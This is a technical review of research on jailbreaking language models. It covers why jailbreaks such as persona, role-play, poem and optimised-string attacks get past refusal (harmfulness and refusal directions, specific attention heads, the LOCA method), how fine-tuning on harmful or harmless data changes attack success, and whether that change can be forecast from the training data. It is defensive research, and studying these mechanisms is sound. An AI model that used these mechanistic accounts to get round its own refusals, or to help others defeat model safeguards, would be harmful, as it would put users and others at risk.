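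Of the four easily jailbroken models, Qwen had the fewest successful attacks after the intervention, but it also lost the most accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for the Llama models and 2.8 for Vicuna and MPT. The results with random vectors show that disruption alone does not explain the effect on attacks, but the accuracy losses mean that the intervention did more than undo a jailbreak.

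### Perceived harm and the decision to refuse

Ball and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks tend to make requests look less harmful to the model. To test this, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. Activations at the end of the instruction were less similar to this direction for successful jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests. The drop was clear in most models but much smaller in MPT.

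They then removed the harmfulness direction $u$ from each jailbreak vector, leaving

$$r_j = v_j - \frac{v_j^\top u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u.$$

For example, if $v_j = (-3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$, then $r_j = (0, 4)$. If jailbreaks work by lowering perceived harm, subtracting $r_j$ should stop fewer of them. In Vicuna 13B, attack success after the intervention rose from 2.3% to 48.0%, so $r_j$ was only modestly better than a random vector. In MPT it rose by just 2 points, so in that model the vectors must work almost entirely through something else. (Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B have the same average and standard deviation in the published table, so one of these rows may be a copying error.)

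Removing the harmfulness part from jailbreak vectors greatly reduced their effect in most models but made the vectors only slightly less similar to each other. Similarity between jailbreak vectors is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreaks work through a similar mechanism.

Attacks that lowered perceived harm more did not reliably succeed more often. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 30–63% of requests, depending on the model. One persona attack caused a smaller drop in Qwen but succeeded on 96% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harm is a central mechanism for most of the models, but not the only mechanism.

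Their harmfulness direction may partly represent refusal. They validated it by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, but adding a pure refusal direction would do the same. When they derived the direction from all the tokens in the request instead of the end of the instruction, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a direction in a model's activations represents harmfulness or only refusal. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. They then showed the model a harmless request and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should change the answer to "Certainly",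 while adding one that represents only refusal should leave it at "No". Both predictions held, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

In three chat models, Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify attacks that had succeeded. It marked 91–100% of attacks with an optimised string as harmful, but only 42–75% of persuasion attacks. Most string attacks therefore seem to weaken refusal but not the harmfulness signal, while persuasion often weakens both.

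Role-play attacks also leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured the difference between activations for harmful requests and for matched harmless ones, with and without a role-play prompt around them. In the late layers of three models, successful role-play left 75–80% of the original difference at the request, but only 9–14% at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model still refused, 26–30% remained at those tokens. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones gives stronger evidence than comparing jailbreaks with plain requests.

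They then swapped activations in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the outputs of three attention heads with those from the same prompt without its fictional scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while swapping random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse swap, which inserted the heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the model's run on the prompt without it, raised the rate by 20.5 points. These heads therefore influence the outcome in both directions.

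When Chowdhury and colleagues steered the activations to undo the average effect of the scenario, refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Such an edit strengthens refusal in general, so it might stop a jailbreak regardless of how the jailbreak works.

### The smallest change that explains one jailbreak

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) doubt that one explanation fits every case, because different jailbreaks may strengthen or weaken different concepts, and the same technique may work differently on requests about violence than on requests about cyberattacks. Their method, LOCA, searches for a small set of changes to the activations that would make the model refuse one particular jailbreak.

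LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. Since the two prompts usually have different lengths, it repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until every token of the jailbroken instruction has a partner. The candidate concepts are features from a sparse autoencoder, each with its own direction $v$. To change one concept at token $i$, LOCA replaces the jailbreak's activation along $v$ with its partner's and leaves the rest alone. For a $v$ of length 1,

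$$\tilde h_i = h_i + v\,v^\top(h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i).$$

Trying every combination of token and concept would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effects from gradients. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the first token of its reply to the plain request and to the jailbreak. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The estimated effect of one change is

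$$\Delta D \approx \big(\nabla_{h_i}D^\top v\big)\,\big((h_i^{\text{plain}}-h_i)^\top v\big).$$

If $D$ falls by 2 for each unit increase along $v$, and the partner's value is 1.5 higher, the change should reduce $D$ by about 3. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on the attacks collected by Kirch and colleagues. Depending on the model, the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded in 222 to 438 pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in early layers restored refusal, as measured by the first token of the reply. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine changes from layer 36 onwards, Qwen3 8B about ten at layer 22, and Gemma 2 2B about twelve by layer 10.

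Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods, which they adapted to the task and which usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both methods average the gradients over all tokens and choose every change at the start. When they made LOCA work the same way, it performed worse, which suggests that the exact token matters and that each change alters the effect of the next.

Kumar and Ahuja interpreted the changes for one attack, a persona jailbreak that asks about illegal weapons. In layer 11 of Llama, two changes were enough. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. They infer that the persona suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a programming task. In layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with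 harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that feature.

LOCA identifies refusal by the first token, which can be misleading. A model may begin by refusing and then comply, or a jailbreak may require the answer to open the same way a refusal does. The plain request and the jailbreak produced the same first word in 10.0% of Llama's eligible pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2's. Kumar and Ahuja also had an automatic judge assess the complete answers for a sample of 50 Llama attacks, and LOCA again stopped more jailbreaks than the other two methods.

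LOCA worked about as well when each token in the jailbreak was paired with a random token from the plain request, which is a more serious problem for the explanations. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may restore refusal by inserting pieces of that general signal, without reversing what the jailbreak did at a particular token. Its step-by-step search is also not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set of changes.

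### Weighing the global and local accounts

The global account is better supported as a claim about how to stop jailbreaks than as a claim about why they work. Ball and colleagues showed that one vector can stop many kinds of jailbreak, but they applied it at every token, and a strong push towards refusal could stop attacks that work in different ways. LOCA makes much smaller and more specific changes, but Kumar and Ahuja interpreted the concepts behind only one attack, so they have not shown that different jailbreaks consistently depend on different concepts. They also did not compare LOCA with subtracting a jailbreak vector.

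Both accounts could be right about different layers. In Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens from the request in early layers, and more of the chat-template tokens after it in middle layers. Different jailbreaks might therefore disturb different concepts in early layers, then weaken the same refusal signal in later ones. This would explain why Ball and colleagues' vectors worked best in middle layers, and why Zhao and colleagues found that string attacks and persuasion had different effects on the harmfulness signal. It also fits Kirch and colleagues' finding that their probes transferred poorly to new attacks.

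Counting which concepts recur across many LOCA explanations would test this idea. If it is right, explanations for different families should overlap little in early layers and more in later ones. The overlap would mean little unless the concepts stayed the same across random choices of partner tokens.

### Forecasts for a new fine-tuned model

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a developer might need only one measurement to predict how vulnerable a new fine-tuned model is, such as how far a standard set of jailbreaks lowers its refusal signal. That measurement would have to vary with attack success across models, and the existing evidence is discouraging. MPT had the smallest drop in perceived harm of the four easily jailbroken models, but most of the jailbreaks Ball and colleagues selected as effective still succeeded on it more than 60% of the time.

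Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe without changing these signals much. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but its harmfulness signal for those requests barely changed. The researchers report similar results for its representation of refusal. A developer who checked only these signals could miss the loss of safety.

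A vector from the upstream model may work differently after fine-tuning. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem steered two versions of Gemma 2 9B towards refusal in the layers where each version's refusal direction was strongest. Attack success fell by 18.8 points in the version trained on explanations, but by only 8 points in the version trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer would therefore need to find the direction and the best layers again for each downstream model.

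If the local account is right, the forecast would need a separate score for each family of attack, because fine-tuning could strengthen a model against persuasion but leave it vulnerable to role-play. LOCA cannot produce these scores directly, since it needs a jailbreak that has already succeeded on the model. A developer could instead use it to find the concepts that attacks exploit in the upstream model, then check whether fine-tuning has changed how the downstream model responds to those concepts. This would save work only if the same concepts explained new attacks, which Kumar and Ahuja did not test.

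## Attack success measured before and after fine-tuning

Attack success rate (ASR) rose with further fine-tuning in most of the text classifiers that researchers have compared. Chat models fine-tuned on harmless data often become less safe early in training, but may end up less safe than the original, about as safe, or safer. Some of the reported changes come from how researchers ran the tests and may have little to do with robustness.

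### Seven ways to fine-tune one vision transformer

Li and colleagues produced 231 fine-tuned image classifiers from one vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million photographs. They used seven methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA, linear probing, BitFit, Adapter, Compacter and IA3. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, and BitFit changes only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. Adapter inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones, Compacter does the same with fewer parameters, and IA3 rescales the activations.

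Li and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on five datasets, from the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10 to collections of bird species (CUB-200) and dog breeds. The attack used 15 steps of PGD and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They repeated it every 50 training steps at first and less often later, which let them track each model's robustness during training.

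On Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, accuracy on unaltered images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked near 25% at about step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. At that point the attack lowered accuracy from about 90% to 10%, so the final attack success rate (ASR) was about 89%.

The early rise in robustness mostly reflects the model learning the task. The upstream model had no output for these 256 classes, so its new last layer started with random weights and could classify almost nothing correctly, with or without an attack. The study therefore has no true figure for robustness before fine-tuning. The later change is more informative, with accuracy under attack falling by about 15 points while ordinary accuracy held steady or improved.

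Stopping fine-tuning early could preserve more robustness on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable while ordinary accuracy rose by its final 2 points. On Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets, accuracy under attack dropped sharply during the final 10-point rise in ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, levelled off during fine-tuning without a similar drop, so the models were not simply getting worse at everything except the training data.

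To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack throughout training. They kept only the points that no other point beat on both measures, then calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LoRA | BitFit | Adapter | Compacter | IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
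| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit had the best trade-off on the two simpler tasks, 81.5% above the average of the seven methods on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter was best on the three more complex tasks, by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on the birds and 57.5% on the dogs. (The paper's text attaches some of these percentages to the wrong datasets. These values follow from the areas.)

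Li and colleagues conclude that complex tasks favour methods that work in or around the attention layers, but the evidence is weak. BitFit came second on all three complex tasks, each time by only 0.01. Adapter works in the same places as Compacter but had the smallest area of all on Caltech-256 and the bird dataset. The areas also don't fit their theoretical model's prediction that simpler tasks produce more robust classifiers, because every method had a smaller area on CIFAR-10 than on Caltech-256.

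Linear probing did worst on the other three datasets, although it leaves every pre-trained layer unchanged. This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' work, which suggests that freezing the early layers should preserve robustness. But their robust models were trained on attacked images, and Li and colleagues' upstream model was not, so it may have had little robustness to preserve.

### Twenty public text classifiers

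Li and colleagues controlled the training themselves, whereas Qin and colleagues tested models that other developers had published. These are closer to what users download, but each upstream model differs from its downstream version in many more ways. Qin and colleagues attacked 20 text classifiers, including ten upstream–downstream pairs, with six methods that edit characters, replace words, rephrase sentences or generate new text. They used 100 texts from each of four English datasets of film and product reviews.

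The average attack success rate was 52.70%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 78%. The two attacks that replace words with synonyms succeeded most often. The choice of review dataset made little difference to the success rate.

ASR was 12.60 points higher on average after fine-tuning. It rose in all eight pairs built on the BERT design, by a mean of 16.84 points, and fell in both pairs built on Electra, by a mean of about 4.4 points (calculated from the other two averages). Electra learns during pre-training to spot words that another network has replaced, and Qin and colleagues suggest that this prepares it for attacks that also replace words.

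This explanation is plausible, but two pairs are weak evidence for it. If two of the ten pairs had improved at random, the chance that they were the two Electra pairs would be 1 in 45. The pattern would be more persuasive if Qin and colleagues had predicted it, but they looked for an explanation after seeing which pairs improved. The Electra models also had different purposes from most of the others. One pair detects suicidal content, and the other was built for Malay and English text.

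A more serious problem is that the English reviews did not suit all the models. One of the two largest rises, of more than 30 points, was from a detector of hate speech in English tweets to a Spanish-language harassment detector. The other, of more than 35, was from FinBERT to a version that sorts statements into environmental, social and governance topics, none of which is a correct label for a film review. Qin and colleagues' ASR includes errors that a model made before the attack, so a model that is merely unsuited to the test will appear to have lost robustness.

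The direction of the average change may still be right. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of ten independent pairs would show a rise only about 5% of the time. But three of the eight BERT pairs share FinBERT as their upstream model, so the pairs are not all independent. The 12.60 points are also a poor estimate of how much robustness a typical classifier loses on its own task.

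### Inputs that defeat both models

Many of the inputs that defeat an upstream model also defeat the downstream one. Qin and colleagues report a transfer rate of 78.57% in their results, but 71.3% in their introduction. Attacks made without using what had worked on the upstream model defeated the downstream models 58.24% of the time. If the upstream attack success rate was 12.60 points lower than that, then texts that the upstream model withstood must have defeated the downstream model roughly 41% of the time. Testing the upstream model therefore helps predict which inputs will defeat the downstream one.

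Jailbreaks carry over in a similar way. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) took prompts that an automated search had optimised against a released chat model and tried them on five models fine-tuned from it. These prompts worked better than ones optimised against unrelated models, and this held for every upstream model they tested. A linear probe on the upstream model's activations could also predict which prompts would transfer, without access to the fine-tuned model.

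The two studies define transfer differently. Qin and colleagues divide by the number of inputs that defeated the upstream model, while Tan and colleagues divide by all the prompts:

$$\text{Qin: } \frac{\#(\text{defeat both})}{\#(\text{defeat upstream})} \qquad\qquad \text{Tan: } \frac{\#(\text{defeat both})}{\#(\text{all prompts})}.$$

If 60 of 100 prompts succeed against the upstream model and 45 of those also succeed against the downstream model, the rate is 75% by the first definition and 45% by the second.

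A high transfer rate does not mean that fine-tuning has made a model more vulnerable. In this example, the downstream model's ASR also depends on the remaining 40 prompts, which do not affect the transfer rate. If 5 of them succeed against the downstream model, its ASR is 50%, 10 points lower than the upstream model's. If 30 succeed, its ASR is 75%, 15 points higher.

### An extra stage of fine-tuning

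In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) attacked each classifier on the task it had just learned, which avoided the mismatch between model and test. They trained ten language models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They fine-tuned one version of each model only on 600 examples of the target task. They fine-tuned the other on 12,000 examples of one of the other two tasks, then on the same 600 examples. Both versions had been fine-tuned, so the comparison isolates the effect of an extra stage, similar to adding a stage to one of Qin and colleagues' chains.

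The extra stage raised the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over two word-replacement attacks, in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. The mean rise was 3.2 percentage points. The paper reports relative changes, which look larger. For example, GPT-2's ASR on gender bias rose from 39.7% to 47.8%, which the paper reports as a 20.4% increase.

Larger versions of a model usually lost less robustness. The mean rise in attack success rate (ASR) was 6.4 points for BERT's base version and 1.6 for its large one. For RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but improved pre-training, the rises were 7.6 points for the base version and 4.1 for the large one. The three largest models, which Turbal and colleagues trained with LoRA, had a mean rise of 0.7 points, but individual results varied widely. For example, Gemma 2B's ASR on political bias fell from 67.7% to 58.7%. Only these three models used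 LoRA, so the results don't separate its effect from that of size.

Whether ASR rises or falls can also depend on the attack. When Phi-2, one of the LoRA models, learned political bias before gender bias, its ASR rose from 29.9% to 41.1% under a gradient-based attack but fell from 72.9% to 69.6% under TextFooler.

Part of any rise in ASR may come from how it is calculated. The usual formula counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and fine-tuning changes which inputs those are. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 texts correctly and the attack flips 35 of them, an ASR of 50%. After fine-tuning, the model classifies another 10 texts correctly, but only by a small margin, and the attack flips all 10. ASR is now 45/80, or 56%, although none of the original 70 has become easier to attack.

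One experiment by Turbal and colleagues seems to show the same effect in reverse. They trained BERT on hate speech, then on the two other tasks, and tested it on hate speech again. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9% as the model forgot the first task, but accuracy under attack barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%. ASR therefore fell from 30.6% to 21.6%. The most likely explanation is that the texts the model forgot how to classify were mostly ones the attack could already flip. Researchers could separate this effect from a real change in robustness by calculating ASR only on inputs that both versions of the model classify correctly.

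### Attacks on models that have not learned the task

ASR is even harder to interpret if the model has not learned the task at all. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, an ASR of 93.75%. RoBERTa had an ASR of 0%, but under a different attack. They conclude that RoBERTa is highly resilient and BERT is not.

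The paper describes no fine-tuning for the test tasks, and its models are the general-purpose base versions. BERT labelled film-review sentences as positive or negative with 48% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. The attack flipped 45 of the 48 correct answers, but these were probably right by luck, so the result is weak evidence of how robust BERT would be after fine-tuning on this task.

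RoBERTa's attack success rate (ASR) of 0% is based on only seven attacks, because it misclassified 13 of the 20 inputs before any attack. If the true ASR were 35%, all seven attacks would still fail about 5% of the time. A classifier that gives every input the same label would also have an ASR of 0%, since no rewording can change its answer. The paper's summary gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20%, but the detailed results give 35%.

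BERT and RoBERTa are much closer in robustness when properly fine-tuned. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained both to classify IMDB film reviews and attacked them with two word-substitution methods. BERT's accuracy under the two attacks was 38.1% and 40.7%, and RoBERTa's was 42.1% and 45.6%. RoBERTa was somewhat more robust, but it still misclassified more than half the reviews under each attack.

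Dong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on attacked texts raised these figures to between 63% and 75%. They suspected that such training makes a model forget useful features from pre-training. To counter this, they rewarded the model for keeping its features $S$ informative about both the label $Y$ and the pre-trained model's features $T$:

$$\max\; I(S;Y) + I(S;T\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The second term asks the model to retain what the upstream model knew beyond the label itself. This added another 2 to 3 points of accuracy under attack, so forgetting seems to explain only a small part of the vulnerability. The much larger gain came from including attacked texts in the training data.

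### Chat models fine-tuned on harmless data

The best-known measurements for chat models are in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who sent 330 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% in Llama 2.

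More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. The table shows the harmfulness rate before and after one epoch (one pass through the training data). Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
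| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the damage worse, but more epochs did not always do so. Mixing 500 examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

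Newer measurements suggest that models tested after one epoch of fine-tuning are close to their most harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two epochs, then less common. By the last epoch, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8-billion-parameter models had roughly returned to their starting level, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved. The final versions were usually the best at the task they were trained for, so developers would be most likely to use them.

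Some of these results reflect errors by the automatic judge. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, the Qwen models often answered safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, which judged the answers, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so it counted damage to the models' ability to answer as a loss of safety. Even for models trained on Alpaca, where incoherent answers were less of a problem, Llama Guard and a second judge that looked for refusals gave different results for the effect of fine-tuning.

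A larger survey found no consistent change in safety either. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on harmless conversations to make 235 variants. Llama 3 8B stayed comparatively stable, Qwen2.5 7B became slightly safer, Gemma 7B lost the most safety, and Mistral 7B varied most. LoRA and IA3 usually did less harm than methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial tokens to accompany each prompt. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between these models and matched ones from a further 96 fine-tuned on programming tasks. The starting model and fine-tuning method therefore seem to have mattered more than whether the harmless data were conversations or code.

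Qi and colleagues and Vishnubhotla and colleagues both used harmful requests without a jailbreak, so their results show how well refusal survives fine-tuning, which is related to jailbreak ASR but not the same. Testing each request once can also make the original model look safer than it is. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unaltered harmful request. At least one response counted as a success for half of the requests under their stricter judge, and for all of them when they only checked for refusal phrases.

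### When fine-tuning raises attack success

Among classifiers, the evidence for a rise in attack success rate (ASR) is strongest for small models that go through another stage of full fine-tuning on a related task. Vision transformers that keep training for accuracy after they have largely learned a task also lose robustness, at least on the harder datasets. In larger language models trained with LoRA, ASR can rise or fall. Fine-tuning on attacked inputs lowers ASR, often by a wide margin. Chat models fine-tuned on harmless data are most likely to give more harmful answers during the first epoch or two, and whether the increase lasts depends on the upstream model and the method.

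A useful predictor must do better than always forecasting that attack success will rise after fine-tuning. For text classifiers, that forecast, which requires no examination of the models, would have been right for eight of Qin and colleagues' ten pairs and 25 of Turbal and colleagues' 30 comparisons. A useful predictor for classifiers must therefore identify the exceptions or estimate the size of the change. For chat models, the same forecast would have been wrong, on average, for three of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' four models by the last epoch, so even predicting the direction of the change would be an achievement.

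## Predicting attack success from the fine-tuning data

A developer can examine fine-tuning data before training or attacking a model, so the data allow the earliest forecast of attack success. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, made the first direct attempt at such a forecast for text classifiers. On datasets not used to train their predictor, its forecasts of attack success rate (ASR) were off by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. But they used only nine datasets and give contradictory explanations of why some datasets produce more robust models. Newer methods for chat models can identify risky training examples but are less successful at forecasting the effect of a whole dataset.

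Pan and Zufelt (2020) had already compared five image datasets in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that image size and contrast strongly affected the success of attacks and defences.

### From a dataset to a forecast

Each case in this study pairs a whole dataset with the ASR of the model fine-tuned on it. To get hundreds of cases, Dang and colleagues drew small datasets from nine public corpora. These contain news articles, encyclopedia entries, questions from Yahoo Answers, banking enquiries, tweets labelled by emoji, and two versions each of Amazon and Yelp reviews, one with star ratings and one with positive or negative labels.

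Dang and colleagues first set aside 100 test texts from each corpus, then collected 500 cases. For each case, they picked a corpus at random, drew 900 training texts from it and computed 13 features of those texts. They then fine-tuned a model such as BERT on the 900 texts and used four methods to attack it on the corpus's test texts. One changes characters, and the other three, including TextFooler, replace words. The average of the four success rates is the number to predict.

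Five of the features describe how spread out the texts are once a sentence encoder has turned each into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Three describe the labels by giving the number of classes and two measures of how unevenly the texts are distributed among them. Four are based on token counts, such as the average length of a text and the number of unique tokens in the dataset. The last is the error rate of a small network trained on the same data, which roughly indicates how hard the task is.

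A random forest then learns to predict ASR from the 13 features by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups the cases using a series of thresholds, such as "more than five classes", and predicts the average ASR of the training cases in the same group.

### Measuring class separation

Two of the most influential features measure how far apart the classes lie. Fisher's discriminant ratio (FR) divides the spread between classes by the spread within them:

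$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad S_B = \sum_{k} N_k\lVert m_k - m\rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k\sum_{i \in C_k}\lVert x_i - m_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, $m_k$ is the average embedding of the $N_k$ texts in class $k$, and $m$ is the average embedding of all the texts. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with positive reviews at 0 and 2 and negative reviews at 8 and 10. The class averages are 1 and 9, and the overall average is 5. Then $S_B = 2 \times 16 + 2 \times 16 = 64$ and $S_W = 1+1+1+1 = 4$, so FR is 16. If the negative reviews move to 2 and 4, both classes have a review at 2 and FR falls to 1.

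The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) combines the same two quantities with the number of texts $N$ and the number of classes $K$. The usual definition is $\mathrm{FR} \times (N-K)/(K-1)$, but the formula that Dang and colleagues print has the ratio upside down:

$$\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{S_W}{S_B}\times\frac{N-K}{K-1}.$$

They report that models were more robust when FR was low and CHI was high. With the printed formula, low FR and high CHI are equivalent, at least among datasets with the same number of classes. With the usual definition, CHI can be high while FR is low only if there are few classes. For 900 texts, the second factor in CHI is 898 with two classes and 68 with 14. Either way, FR and CHI together provide little more information than FR and the number of classes.

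Two other features were clearly related to ASR. Models were more robust when their training data contained more unique tokens, which Dang and colleagues attribute to the benefits of diverse text. Models were less robust when the data had more classes, perhaps because an attacker who only needs a wrong answer has more wrong answers to aim for.

### Errors on familiar and unseen corpora

Dang and colleagues compared the random forest with linear regression and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between predicted and actual ASR. An error of 0.037 means 3.7 percentage points.

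| Predictor | BERT: familiar corpora | BERT: unseen corpora | RoBERTa: familiar corpora | RoBERTa: unseen corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Linear regression | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.176 |

The paper's text swaps the random forest's two figures for familiar corpora, but its table agrees with the slides that Dang and colleagues published.

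The errors on unseen corpora are small compared with the differences between models. The published statistics imply that ASR had a standard deviation of about 19 points in these tests, so always predicting the average would have given a root mean square error of the same size. The random forest's error was about 6 points. It also correctly predicted lower ASR when the training data included attacked texts.

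Forecasts were poor for datasets with more than ten classes. Dang and colleagues merged the 77 categories of banking enquiry, and the emoji labels, into 2 to 14 groups, so the study did not test how well the method works for a classifier with dozens of classes.

They also trained the predictor on three models and tested it on a fourth. The root mean square error ranged from 0.061 to 0.100, but the four models were BERT, RoBERTa and a distilled version of each (a smaller model trained to imitate the original), so the training data always included the unseen model's original or distilled counterpart. Predicting Electra's ASR from the other four models would have been a harder test, since Qin and colleagues found that it changed in the opposite direction to BERT's after fine-tuning.

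### Nine corpora, not 500 datasets

Datasets from the same corpus are random samples of the same texts, and their models are tested on the same 100 texts. On familiar corpora, a predictor could therefore do well by identifying the corpus and predicting its usual ASR. The number of classes and the average text length would be enough to identify most of the nine corpora. Gradient boosting seems to have done something like this, because its error for RoBERTa rose from 2.8 points on familiar corpora to 17.6 on unseen ones.

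To test on unseen corpora, Dang and colleagues trained on five corpora, validated on two and tested on two. This is the right kind of test, but two corpora provide only two independent results, however many datasets come from each. If one has an ASR of around 40% and the other around 75%, a predictor that gets those two averages right will appear to explain nearly all the variation.

The unseen corpora were not entirely new either, since four of the nine consist of Amazon or Yelp reviews. If one of these four is in the test set and the rest of the split is random, there is a 55 in 56 chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

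The training and test texts for each model also came from the same corpus. If long reviews are easier or harder to attack than short questions, features of the training texts will predict ASR even if training on them has no effect on robustness. Qin and colleagues found that the choice of test dataset had little effect on average ASR, but all four of their test datasets contained reviews.

In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the test texts the same and changing only the training data. They fine-tuned BERT on a dataset, attacked each training example after every epoch and averaged its loss over the epochs. Examples with a low average loss were hard to attack. They then trained new models on only the more robust or less robust half of the examples. SST-2 contains film reviews, and QQP contains pairs of questions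 that may or may not mean the same thing.

| Training data | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: accuracy under TextFooler | QQP: accuracy | QQP: accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Most robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Least robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 86.2% | 18.3% |

On SST-2, these figures correspond to an ASR of 74% for the most robust half and 95% for the least robust half. This is strong evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data affects robustness. But random samples from one corpus would all contain a similar mixture of robust and non-robust examples, so Dang and colleagues' predictor could learn little about this effect. Zheng and colleagues' method for identifying robust examples also requires training and attacking a model first.

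There seems to be no published replication of the 13-feature predictor on other corpora.

### The time a forecast saves

In Dang and colleagues' example, the forecast took 153 seconds, almost all of it spent computing the features. Fine-tuning and attacking the model took 4,808 seconds, about 31 times as long. In other cases, the forecast was up to 193 times faster than fine-tuning and attacking the model.

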